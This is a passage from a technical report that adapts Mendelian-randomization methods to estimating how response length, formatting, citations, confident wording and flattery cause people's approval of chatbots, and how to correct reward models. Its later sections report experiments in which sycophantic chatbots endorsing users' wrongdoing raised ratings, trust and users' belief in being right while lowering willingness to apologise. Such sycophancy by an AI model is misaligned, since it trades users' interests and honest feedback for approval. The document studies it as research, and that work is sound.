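where γⱼ is the instrument's effect on the feature, Γⱼ is its effect on the outcome, β is the feature's true effect, and αⱼ is the instrument's direct effect, meaning everything that reaches the outcome by another route. Dividing by γⱼ gives a Wald ratio of β + αⱼ/γⱼ, which is correct only if αⱼ is zero.

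The standard way to combine the ratios is inverse-variance weighting, which gives more weight to the more precise ones:

β(IVW) = Σ wⱼ(Γⱼ/γⱼ) / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = γⱼ²/σⱼ²

Here σⱼ is the standard error of Γⱼ. On a graph of Γ against γ, this estimate is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. It is correct if every direct effect is zero, or if the direct effects happen to cancel out.

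Suppose a service randomly assigns users to a reference model or to one of five others, which all write longer responses. Each extra hundred words raises approval by 1 percentage point. The five models also each raise approval by 2 points for reasons unrelated to length, such as a friendlier tone.

| Model | Extra words | Rise in approval | Wald ratio, per hundred words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
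| B | 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 150 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| D | 200 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| E | 250 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

If all five rises are equally precise, inverse-variance weighting gives 2.09 points per hundred words, more than twice the true effect.

The disagreement between the ratios is a warning sign. Cochran's Q tests whether it is larger than chance would produce:

Q = Σ wⱼ(Γⱼ/γⱼ − β(IVW))²

If all the instruments are valid and share one true effect, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of instruments minus one. With a standard error of 0.5 points on each rise in approval, Q is 14.5 and the p-value is 0.006. With a standard error of 0.9, as in the invented concise-prompt experiment, Q is 4.5 and the p-value is 0.34, so the test would not detect the problem. A high Q doesn't prove that there is a separate route either, because one model may mainly lengthen programming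 answers and another factual ones, and length may matter more for programming.

### MR-Egger

Bowden and colleagues adapted a method called Egger regression, which researchers use to detect bias from small studies when they pool published results. Their version, MR-Egger, fits the same line without forcing it through the origin:

Γⱼ = β₀ + βγⱼ

The analyst first codes every instrument so that it increases the feature. The intercept β₀ then estimates the average direct effect, and the slope estimates the effect of the feature. In the five-model example, the points lie exactly on a line with intercept 2 and slope 1, so MR-Egger gives the right answer even though every instrument is invalid. The method works because a fixed direct effect biases the Wald ratio less when the instrument is stronger. As the extra length rises from 50 to 250 words, the ratio falls from 5.0 towards the true value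 of 1.

The key assumption is that the direct effects are unrelated to the strength of the instruments, known as InSIDE (instrument strength independent of direct effect). Yao and colleagues give the size of the error when this fails:

slope = β + Cov(α, γ) / Var(γ)

Under the InSIDE assumption, the covariance between the instruments' strengths and their direct effects approaches zero only as the number of instruments grows, so with five models as instruments it could be far from zero by chance.

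MR-Egger is also imprecise. In Bowden and colleagues' 2015 simulations with 25 valid instruments, its standard errors were about twice as large as those of inverse-variance weighting. It detected a real effect in 12% to 35% of simulated datasets, depending on sample size, compared with 50% to 98% for inverse-variance weighting. The intercept test needs many instruments. When direct effects were positive on average, it detected them 94% of the time with 150 instruments, 67% with 50, and 8.5% with five. An intercept near zero in a comparison of five chatbots is therefore weak evidence that no other route exists.

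The same paper shows how the correction can remove a real effect. With 29 variants, the inverse-variance weighted estimate was that each extra 1 mmHg of systolic blood pressure raised the odds of coronary artery disease by 5.5%. The MR-Egger estimate was only 1.5%, with an interval that included zero, and for diastolic pressure it was slightly negative. Randomized trials have established that lowering blood pressure protects the heart. The MR-Egger intervals were wide enough to be compatible with those trials, but the point estimates alone would have been misleading.

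*Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses* therefore recommends using MR-Egger to check the main analysis, not to replace it. The paper also explains that errors in measuring the instruments' effects on the exposure shrink the slope. Generating more text can nearly eliminate this bias.

### Medians and modes

Another approach is to assume that most of the instruments are valid. If more than half are, the median Wald ratio will be close to the true effect in a large enough sample, however wrong the others are. The simple median counts every ratio equally. The weighted median, which Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, uses the weights wⱼ from above, scaled to add up to 1. It arranges the ratios from smallest to largest and places each one at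 the percentile

pⱼ = 100 × (w₁ + … + wⱼ − wⱼ/2)

The estimate is the value at the 50th percentile, interpolated between the two nearest ratios. Valid instruments must carry at least half of the weight, but they can be fewer than half of the instruments.

*Sensitivity Analyses for Robust Causal Inference from Mendelian Randomization Analyses* calls the difference between these two conditions subtle, but with few instruments it can be large. In the five-model example, D and E carry 75% of the weight because they change length the most. If only those two have a direct effect, again of 2 points, three of the five instruments are valid but carry only 25% of the weight. The second row of this table shows the results. The true effect is 1 in every row.

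| Direct effect on approval | Inverse-variance weighting | MR-Egger slope (intercept) | Simple median | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points for every model | 2.09 | 1.0 (2.0) | 2.33 | 1.95 |
| 2 points for D and E only | 1.65 | 2.2 (−1.0) | 1.0 | 1.81 |
| 1.5 points per extra hundred words | 2.5 | 2.5 (0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

MR-Egger is the only correct method in the first row and the worst in the second. The 2015 paper described it as more robust than the standard method even when InSIDE fails. Later work by other researchers showed that MR-Egger can be more biased than the standard method. Bowden (2017), in *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression*, broadly accepted their warning against relying on MR-Egger too heavily.

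A third option is the mode-based estimate, which Hartwig, Davey Smith and Bowden (2017) proposed in *Robust inference in summary data Mendelian randomization*. This estimate is the value around which the most ratios cluster, so it can work even when most instruments are invalid, provided the valid ones form the largest group with similar ratios.

These methods can change a study's conclusion. Bowden and colleagues (2016) applied them to 185 variants associated with blood fats. Inverse-variance weighting suggested that both LDL and HDL cholesterol affect heart disease, while the weighted median and MR-Egger suggested that HDL has no effect, in line with the drug trials.

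These methods have a mixed record in larger tests. *Benchmarking Mendelian Randomization methods for causal inference* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 methods on real data where the true effect was zero. Its test for pleiotropy paired 11 exposures, such as adult behaviours and traits related to ageing, with seven childhood traits that the exposures could not have affected. Nine of the methods, including inverse-variance weighting and the weighted median, produced too many false positives. MR-Egger and the weighted mode did not. MR-Egger's imprecision may have helped, because a given bias is less likely to be statistically significant when the confidence interval is wide. In the simulations in *A latent outcome variable approach for Mendelian randomization*, however, the weighted mode produced many false positives as the share of invalid instruments grew, as did the weighted median.

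### When better models also write more

In the last row of the table, the direct effect is proportional to the extra length. The five models raise approval by 1.25, 2.5, 3.75, 5 and 6.25 points, so every Wald ratio is 2.5. Q and the MR-Egger intercept are both zero, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that each extra hundred words raises approval by 2.5 points.

More data can't fix this, because five instruments give five equations of the form Γⱼ = βγⱼ + αⱼ with six unknowns, β and the five direct effects αⱼ. Yao and colleagues point out that every method must therefore make an assumption about the direct effects that the data cannot test. They advise comparing methods that rely on different assumptions, which would expose the problem in the first two rows of the table but not in the last.

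*Identification and Estimation of the Bi-Directional MR with Some Invalid Instruments*, by Xie, Yao and colleagues, proposes a check for invalid instruments. It uses one instrument to estimate the effect of the exposure on the outcome, subtracts that effect from the outcome, and tests whether what remains is correlated with another instrument. Two invalid instruments can still pass if the ratio of the effect on the exposure to the effect on the outcome is the same for both. Xie and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, since only a vanishingly small share of possible values would make the ratios exactly equal. Geneticists can often treat such an exact match as a very unlikely coincidence.

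For AI models, approximate proportionality could easily arise from a common cause. A developer who puts more effort into training may get a model that explains more, makes fewer mistakes and writes longer answers. Reinforcement learning against a reward model could have the same effect, because more training would increase every feature that the reward model scores highly. Bowden and colleagues (2015) warn that InSIDE fails when a variant affects the outcome through a confounder of the exposure and the outcome. The quality of a model's training is a similar confounder here.

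A series of system prompts can have the same problem. If "give some detail", "give more detail" and "give a great deal of detail" add examples in proportion to words, the estimates from the three prompts will agree but provide no more information about exclusion than an estimate from one prompt would.

Developers also learn from each other and train on similar data, so their models are not independent experiments. A closer genetic parallel is a study that takes all its variants from one region of the genome. *Integrating genetic data with biological insight* explains that pleiotropic effects are probably not independent in that case, though they plausibly are when the variants come from distinct regions. The estimates from ten similar chatbots may therefore share one bias, and their median or mode would reproduce it.

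The errors in the five comparisons are also correlated, because a chance error in the single reference model's approval rate affects all five. Burgess, Butterworth and Thompson (2013), in *Mendelian Randomization Analysis With Multiple Genetic Variants Using Summarized Data*, found that methods of this kind overstate their precision when genetic variants are correlated. In the five-model example, with equal groups of users and a standard error of 0.5 for each comparison, the usual formula gives inverse-variance weighting a standard error of 0.13 points per hundred words, when the correct figure is 0.22.

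The choice of reference also determines which instruments look invalid. In the first row of the table, all five models share an advantage of 2 points, so the reference is the one that differs. If the analyst uses model C as the reference instead, the ratios for A, B, D and E are all 1 and only the old reference gives a different ratio, so the simple median is correct. Repeating the analysis with each model as the reference is easy and would reveal this case. It would not help in the last row, where every comparison between two models gives 2.5.

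### Multivariable Mendelian randomization

When researchers know what the other route is, they can measure it. Multivariable Mendelian randomization includes several exposures in one equation:

Γⱼ = β₁γ₁ⱼ + β₂γ₂ⱼ + αⱼ

For a chatbot, γ₁ⱼ might be instrument j's effect on response length and γ₂ⱼ its effect on the number of worked examples. A regression of Γ on both, without an intercept, estimates each feature's effect with the other held fixed. The regression needs at least as many instruments as features, and the instruments must change the features in different proportions. Any effects the instruments have on quality other than through these features must be zero or average out to zero.

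Suppose the extra 1.5 points per hundred words in the last row of the table come from worked examples. Each model adds 0.3 examples per response for every extra hundred words, and each example raises approval by 5 points. Data from the five models can't separate the effect of a hundred extra words (β₁) from the effect of one example (β₂), because any values that satisfy β₁ + 0.3β₂ = 2.5 fit perfectly. The fit is the same if a hundred extra words raise approval by 2.5 points and examples have no effect, or if each example raises approval by 8.3 points and length has no effect.

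Adding one instrument that changes the features in different proportions solves the problem. Suppose the service tries a system prompt that replaces some of the explanation with examples. The prompt adds 0.3 examples per response without changing the length, and approval rises by 1.5 points. Each example then raises approval by 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 points, which leaves 1 point per hundred words for length. But these estimates now depend entirely on that one prompt. If its effect on approval has a standard error of 0.9 points, the 95% interval for the effect of length runs from about −0.8 to 2.8, even if every other number is exact.

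Geneticists can't choose the proportions in which a variant affects different exposures. *Multivariable Mendelian Randomization With Weak Instruments* compares estimators as those effects become more correlated, among other difficulties. AI researchers have more control, because they can test system prompts on generated text and select a set in which some mainly change length, others mainly change examples, and others change tone. The method still can't adjust for a feature that nobody measured, such as how confident the responses sound.

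### Pairs from the same model

Two responses from the same model also differ in many features. Athey and colleagues ask what such pairs can reveal about two features at once. This is difficult because the only random choice is which response a user gets. If one response has both a list and a worked example and the other has neither, every user who gets the list also gets the example.

The 400 discordant pairs in the earlier invented service might divide like this:

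| Where the worked example appears | Pairs | Effect of seeing the response with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the response with the list | 160 | +13 points |
| Only in the response without the list | 40 | −7 points |
| In both responses or neither | 200 | +3 points |

The average over all 400 pairs is still the bundled effect of 6 points. Athey and colleagues show that only pairs that differ in lists but match on worked examples identify the effect of lists with worked examples held fixed. Here that effect is 3 points. Selecting the matching pairs is safe because the coin can't change whether two responses match. If a model always changes the two features together, there are no such pairs, and sampling from that model can never separate the features' effects.

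The estimate applies only to prompts that produce tied pairs, and other features may still differ within those pairs. With 200 tied pairs, the estimate's standard error is about 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect, the service would need about 8,400 tied pairs, or 42,000 rated prompts if a fifth of prompts produce one. Requiring ties on more features leaves fewer usable pairs. If half of the pairs are tied on each of five independent features, only one pair in 32 is tied on all of them.

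### Adjusting for measured features

A regression can use all 400 pairs if the analyst assumes that effects add up and are the same in every group. When the list and the example are in the same response, their effects sum to 13 points. When they are in different responses, the effect of the list minus that of the example is −7 points. Solving these two equations gives 3 points for the list and 10 for the example. The regression combines this information with the tied pairs, which reduces the standard error from about 7 points to 5.4.

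The additivity assumption may be wrong, for instance because a worked example is easier to follow inside a list. The tied pairs provide a rough check, since they should give the same answer as the regression if the assumption holds. They do here only because the invented effects were chosen to add up.

A deeper problem is that readers respond to features that researchers don't set directly, but infer from the text or never think of. Statisticians call these latent treatments. Randomly choosing which of two texts each user sees makes the two groups of users comparable, but the texts can still differ in several features at once. If lists tend to come with a confident tone, and nobody has measured confidence, the regression's estimate for lists will include the effect of confidence. Sample splitting helps a researcher look for such features, but the search will always miss some.

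### How large a missing feature would have to be

Analysts can calculate how much an unmeasured feature could change the estimate. In a linear regression, the size of the bias from leaving out one feature is

|bias| = √(R²ᵧ × R²ₓ / (1 − R²ₓ)) × SDᵧ / SDₓ

R²ₓ is the share of the variation in the tested feature that the missing feature explains, after adjusting for the measured features. R²ᵧ is the share of the variation in approval that the missing feature explains, after adjusting for the measured features and the tested feature. SDₓ and SDᵧ are the standard deviations of the tested feature and approval after the same adjustments. The two shares are unknown, but an analyst who sets an upper limit on each can calculate an upper limit on the bias.

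In the invented pairs, SDᵧ is about 0.49 and SDₓ about 0.45. A missing feature that explained just under 3% of the variation in lists and the same share of the variation in approval would produce a bias of 3 points, as large as the entire estimated effect of lists. Comparing this feature with one that researchers measured makes it easier to judge whether it is plausible. Worked examples explain about 18% of the variation in lists and 0.4% of the variation in approval, and leaving them out raised the estimate from 3 points to 6. An unmeasured feature of the same strength could therefore account for all of the remaining 3 points.

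The formula also shows why it is hard to avoid the trade-off between fidelity and overlap that Lin and colleagues describe. Measuring more of the text leaves less of the approval for a missing feature to explain, which reduces R²ᵧ. But it also leaves less of the variation in lists unexplained by the measured features, which reduces SDₓ and magnifies any remaining bias.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the tested feature can't have an effect, so any apparent effect must come from something else. Hu and colleagues used childhood traits as outcomes, which a habit acquired in adulthood can't change. They chose traits that were genetically correlated with most of the exposures. The correlation matters because a control is informative only if the suspected bias would show up in it.

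One suitable control for length is a set of prompts that fix the length of the answer, such as requests for a summary of exactly 100 words. If users still prefer one model's answers to these prompts, extra words can't be the reason. This comparison can expose the bias in the last row of the table, which the statistical methods did not detect. On fixed-length prompts, the five models would raise approval by 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3 and 3.75 points through their better content. Subtracting these figures from the rises on ordinary prompts leaves 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points, which matches the true effect of 1 point per hundred words.

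The subtraction assumes that better content affects ratings equally for both kinds of prompt. But a good model may have less room to stand out in a 100-word summary than in a long tutorial, and then the control would remove too little of the bias. Finding no effect in the control is reassuring only if there were enough ratings to detect a bias large enough to matter.

An outcome can also serve as a control. For questions with a single checkable answer, a program can test whether changing the system prompt affects the share of correct answers. If a prompt meant only to add bullet points also makes the answers more accurate, it can raise approval through accuracy as well as through the bullet points. The placebo test on the unshown response isn't specific enough for this purpose. Athey and colleagues show that either a correlated second feature or differences between users can make it fail.

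Reward models allow a further check. *MR-link-2* notes that in human genetics, researchers rarely know for certain whether one trait affects another, which makes it hard to tell which methods work. With a reward model, researchers can estimate a feature's effect on the score by rewriting responses, then see whether the five-model analysis gives the same answer when the score replaces human approval. If rewriting shows that a hundred extra words raise predicted approval by 1 point but the five models imply 2.5, the instruments also affect the score through something other than length. The same is probably true of human approval. Agreement between the two estimates is less informative, because people may notice things that the reward model ignores, such as a bug in a program.

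### Reporting a range

Since no single method is safe, a study should report a range, using a rule fixed before anyone looks at the ratings. A reasonable rule is to choose several estimates that depend on different assumptions, including at least one estimate that uses a negative control, and to report the range from the lowest confidence limit to the highest. Averaging the estimates would make little sense, because when they disagree, at least one assumption is false, and the resulting error carries over into the average. The report should also state which assumption produces each end of the range.

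In the last row of the table, inverse-variance weighting gives 2.5 points per hundred words, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 2.9. If the fixed-length prompts have as many ratings as the ordinary ones, the corrected estimate is 1.0, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6. The reported range covers both intervals, from 0.4 to 2.9. The lower end relies on the fixed-length prompts being a fair comparison, and the upper end relies on the choice of model affecting ratings only through length. The true effect could lie outside the range if both assumptions are wrong, for instance if the wordier models' ordinary summaries also have a feature that irritates raters and is absent from their short ones.

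The range is wide, but it can still settle some questions about a reward model. If adding a hundred words through rewriting raises predicted approval by 4 points, the reward model gives length too much weight under either assumption. If it raises predicted approval by 2 points, the model could be giving length too much or too little weight, and the developer has no good reason yet to change that weight.

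## What is known about length, formatting, citations and flattery

Researchers have studied people's reactions to a few common features in two ways. Some measure how often the response with more of a feature wins in existing votes. Others change the feature themselves, by rewriting responses or instructing a model to write differently, and compare people's judgements. The two methods agree about some features but not others, often because something else in the responses changed along with the feature.

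### Length

Compar:IA, the French government's arena, shows visitors two responses and asks which is better. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 of its votes on responses from 116 models. They added features of the responses to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + Σ γⱼΔⱼ)

β(A) is a rating for the model that wrote response A, Δⱼ is the difference in feature j between the two responses, in standard deviations, and γⱼ is how strongly that difference predicts the vote. Because each model has its own rating, a model that is both better and wordier than its rivals doesn't by itself make length look beneficial. But when a model writes more than it usually does, it may also be explaining more, and the regression can't separate the effects of length and explanation.

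With 13 features in the regression, a response one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning. Between two otherwise evenly matched responses, that means a 52% chance of winning instead of 50%. The association was much stronger among answers shorter than the median (44.6% higher odds) than among longer ones (6.3%). Short answers are probably more likely to leave out something the reader wanted.

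Other datasets give very different figures. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports similar regressions on SciArena and ResearchQA, two sets of expert judgements about answers to scientific questions.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Change in the chance of winning for a response one standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|
| compar:IA | 127,092 | +2.0 points |
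| SciArena | 12,249 | −1.2 points, compatible with zero |
| ResearchQA | 169 | +21.4 points |

Hou and colleagues suggest that the two scientific datasets differ because of their judges, their procedures and the responses compared. In ResearchQA, any advantage of the wordier model could also appear as an effect of length, because every comparison is between the same two models and the regression doesn't control for which one wrote each response.

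Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model pick the more verbose response in each pair and compared its picks with people's choices. Their measure, called strength, is

strength = (2p − 1) × (share of pairs in which the responses differ on the trait)

where p is how often people chose the response with more of the trait when the two differed. If responses differ in verbosity in 80% of pairs and people choose the wordier one in 60% of those, the strength is 0.16. That happens to be the value for Chatbot Arena, a large public arena since renamed LMArena. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several kinds of judges assessed the same 10,000 pairs, it was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Since all of them saw the same responses, the gap between experts and non-experts must come from the judges. A reward model trained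 on non-experts' choices would therefore learn a stronger preference for length than one trained on experts' choices.

The clearest randomized evidence concerns people's confidence in an answer rather than their opinion of its quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to each judge 40 answers from language models, estimating the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers balanced three lengths of explanation and three levels of stated certainty across questions and participants. For GPT-3.5, one of the models used, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and the shortest, which gave no reasons, 9.

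People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, so the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it made none. But the extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, both only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

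This result mixes the effects of length and content, because the researchers got the short explanations by telling the model to use as few words as possible, which also removed reasons. Rewriting doesn't fully avoid the problem. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' printed example of added length, the wordier answer about exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day. RATE's finding that length has little effect on reward scores, once other changes cancel out, may or may not hold for people's ratings.

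If a chat service ran the concise-prompt experiment, it would measure the effect on ratings instead of confidence. It should report results for short and long answers separately, because the compar:IA figures suggest that averaging them could hide a large benefit from lengthening short answers.

### Formatting

In the compar:IA data, bold text, headers and lists are all associated with winning, but the estimates depend heavily on which other features are in the regression. This table shows the increase in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. The last column uses slightly fewer votes.

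| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7%, not significant |

Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, citations and flattery, so testing one feature alone credits it with the effects of the others. Zilinskas and colleagues found the most stable estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety, which is the share of different words within a moving window of 50. Greater variety went with 16.8% higher odds of an answer being preferred. The estimate fell to 11.7% when they left out common function words and to 13.3% when they left out capitalized words. Varied vocabulary may still be a sign of more specific content, in which case swapping in synonyms wouldn't make people like an answer more.

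LMArena has offered rankings adjusted for length and formatting since 2024. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that the adjustment changed the ranking but couldn't show whether formatting was a bias or a sign of better answers. They reasoned that if formatting were only a bias, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to benchmarks that don't use votes. Among 38 models, the rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for all 13 features. These differences could be due to chance, so the comparison supports neither explanation. It does suggest caution about treating the adjusted ranking as more accurate, especially since the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

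Experiments support a causal effect of lists on people's choices. When only one of two responses in the reward models' training data used list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made by rewriting, people favored lists considerably more, choosing them about as often as the reward models did (89.5%).

The near-zero estimate for lists in compar:IA doesn't necessarily contradict this. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a list with running text, on short questions that often suit a list. The compar:IA regression estimates the effect of additional list items in answers with a median length of 691 tokens (words or pieces of words), holding bold text, headers and length fixed. Using a list instead of no list may help readers a lot even if going from ten items to fifteen doesn't help at all.

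The effect of bold text still needs to be tested in a separate experiment. Its association with winning was 15.8% when people voted after one exchange but 3.1% when they voted after several. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that readers rely on visible structure when they have little other information. But visitors choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways. An arena could test this explanation by randomizing both whether it displays the bold text and when it asks for the vote.

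Sampling two responses from one model would at least remove differences between models, which the compar:IA regression can only adjust for on average. If the 11% figure were right, people would choose the response with one standard deviation more bold text 52.6% of the time. A study would need about 2,900 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that preference, and it would still measure a bundled effect.

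### Citations

People seem to like answers that draw on varied sources but dislike a large number of citations. Hou and colleagues measured variety with entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. As an invented example, an answer that cites four sources twice each has a diversity of 2. An answer that cites one of them five times and the others once each has a diversity of about 1.55, although both contain eight citations.

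In SciArena, answers with one standard deviation more diversity were 1.8 points more likely to win, and answers with one standard deviation more citations were 3.5 points less likely to win. In ResearchQA, the same increase in diversity went with an 11.7-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in citations with a 6.5-point lower chance. Judges also preferred answers whose citations matched the reference list, and answers with one standard deviation more mismatches were 10.1 points less likely to win.

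The estimate for the number of citations may reflect a dislike of repetition. The regression compares answers with equal citation diversity, and among these, an answer with more citations mostly cites the same sources more often. The estimate therefore doesn't imply that removing the only citation to a useful paper would make an answer more popular.

Hou and colleagues state that their results are correlations. An answer with varied sources may simply cover the subject better. The researchers adjusted for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other, but an automatic measure of overlap doesn't measure whether the extra content was good. Both SciArena models received the same retrieved documents, so the favoured model can't have been preferred for finding better papers.

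In their only experiments, the researchers used language models as judges and altered an answer's reference list without changing its text. Replacing publication years with wrong ones or shuffling the words in titles made the judges less likely to prefer the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Oddly, random wrong years in the past reduced preference more than years in the future, even though future years are plainly impossible. These results are a poor guide to how people would react, because the language models couldn't open the sources and the human judges in both datasets could.

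To study human judges, researchers could give one model the same question and documents many times, then show people pairs of answers that differ in how often they repeat a citation. They could also hide the repeated citations from randomly chosen readers, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged.

### Confidence and complex language

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used system prompts to make models write more or less assertively, or in more or less complex language. This early experiment varied the prompts much as an instrumental-variable study would. One group of people rated the quality of the 1,500 responses from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

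Assertive and complex responses got slightly higher quality ratings than ordinary ones, and cautious responses got the lowest. The people marking errors missed some factual mistakes in all the responses, but more in assertive ones and fewer in cautious ones. Quality correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, though people may also see good answers as assertive because they are good.

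The cautious instruction is a poor instrument for tone because it also affects refusals and content. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and one model given this instruction explained how to make regular gin when asked how to make sloe gin. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results and report that including them made little difference. But the instruction affects which prompts get refusals, so leaving refusals out means the remaining cautious answers cover a different mix of prompts from the other answers.

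Other evidence makes it more likely that confident wording affects what people believe. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were considerably more confident in an answer when "I am not sure" was changed to "I am somewhat sure", or when "I am somewhat sure" was changed to "I am sure". This held for all three models they tested. Findeis and colleagues found a strength of 0.10 for confident statements in Chatbot Arena.

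The evidence on complex language conflicts. In Hosking and colleagues' study, an instruction to write like an expert slightly raised ratings, but people favored jargon less in Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs than in ordinary data. One likely reason is accuracy, which adding jargon can't improve. Hosking and colleagues' own checks found fewer factual errors in the complex responses, so people may have rated those responses higher because they were more accurate.

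### Flattery

Experiments on flattery also seem to disagree because they changed different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add praise and agreement, such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People chose the flattering version only about half the time, but they were judging answers to opinions that someone else had supposedly expressed, so the compliments weren't aimed at them.

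Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a deeper kind of flattery, in which a chatbot endorses what the user has done. In two of their three experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either supportive or critical. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the supportive or critical version.

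| Outcome on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these effects are statistically significant. People also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the imagined disputes, participants wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a supportive reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

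In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and this had no significant effect on its quality rating. This helps to reconcile the experiments, because people may care much more about whether a response takes their side than about how friendly it sounds. If so, a labeller that counts compliments would miss the part of flattery that affects ratings.

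The experiments had no neutral condition, so the 0.46-point difference could arise because people like support, dislike criticism, or both. Cheng and colleagues report that readers often took replies meant to be neutral as supportive, which makes a neutral condition hard to construct.

With natural variation, researchers wouldn't have to construct an alternative to the supportive response. A chatbot may support a user on one run and question the user's account on the next. Comparing these responses would show how much people prefer support to the alternative the model actually writes, which may be milder than the criticism in the experiments. We don't know how many prompts would produce both. On average, eleven models supported the poster in 51% of Reddit disputes where readers had blamed the poster, but this could happen even if each model always gave the same verdict on a given dispute.

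### Judged quality and quality

Suppose a natural-variation study found that supporting the user raises ratings by 0.46 points, and a reward model weighted support by exactly that amount. The reward model would pass the test, because it correctly predicts how support affects people's judgements. Training a chatbot with it would still make the chatbot more supportive of people who have behaved badly.

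A feature can therefore cause higher ratings without being one that developers should reward. Hosking and colleagues distinguish between a pleasing response and a useful one. They also tested how well ten types of error predicted overall quality ratings. Refusing to answer lowered the predicted rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because checking facts takes effort. Similarly, long explanations made people in an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues more confident without making them better at spotting wrong answers.

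More ratings of the same kind won't close this gap. Measuring how often users come back wouldn't either, because participants were more willing to return to the supportive chatbot. But researchers can use the same designs with other outcomes, comparing two responses to one prompt by whether the user apologized afterward, the answer was correct, or the user still approved of the advice a month later.

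Choosing the outcome requires a judgement about what is good for people, which can't come from the data. In Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, nobody established who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts. Some participants may have owed no apology, and a chatbot that talked them out of apologising may have helped them. So the evidence that supportive replies change people's intentions is stronger than the evidence that the change is always harmful. Even where it is harmful, no experiment can determine how much satisfaction is worth giving up to prevent it.

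Conversely, a hidden bug may not affect the rating from a user who never runs the program. A causal test would correctly find that the bug doesn't affect judged quality, but a developer would still want the reward model to penalize it.

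## Using the result to correct a reward model

If a developer wants a reward model to agree with people about a feature, the correction depends on the difference between how much the feature raises predicted approval and how much it raises actual approval. In the invented concise-prompt experiment, each additional 100 words raised predicted approval by 4.2 points and actual approval by 1.0. The difference is 3.2 points per 100 words, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 4.6.

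The developer also needs a margin, the smallest difference worth correcting. With a margin of 1 point per 100 words, the results might look like this (the other intervals are invented too):

| Reward slope minus human slope, 95% interval | Conclusion | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 to 4.6 | The reward model overvalues length | Reduce its slope by about 3.2, which leaves 1.0 |
| −0.6 to 0.6 | The slopes agree closely enough | Leave the reward model alone |
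| −4.5 to −1.5 | The reward model undervalues length | Increase its slope, or collect training pairs that vary more in length |
| −2 to 3 | The data can't settle it | Collect more ratings first |

Changing the weight on length assumes that length caused the difference, rather than something else that the instruction altered.

The correction should bring the reward model's slope on each feature to the human slope, rather than to zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which they had rewritten the losing response to be wordier, vaguer, more flattering, or fuller of lists or jargon. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and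 flattery less often than people did, so training against these features moved the models further from people's preferences.

### An insignificant effect may still matter

A non-significant effect on people is not enough reason to remove a feature from the reward altogether. In the concise-prompt experiment, the human slope for length was not significant but could still have been 2 points per 100 words. If it was, removing length would introduce a new error, because the reward would ignore a real effect on human judgments.

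In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter, rather than that it is zero. The developer chooses a margin δ and tests two claims, that the slope is at least δ and that it is at most −δ. If the developer can reject both at the 5% level, they can treat the slope as negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ.

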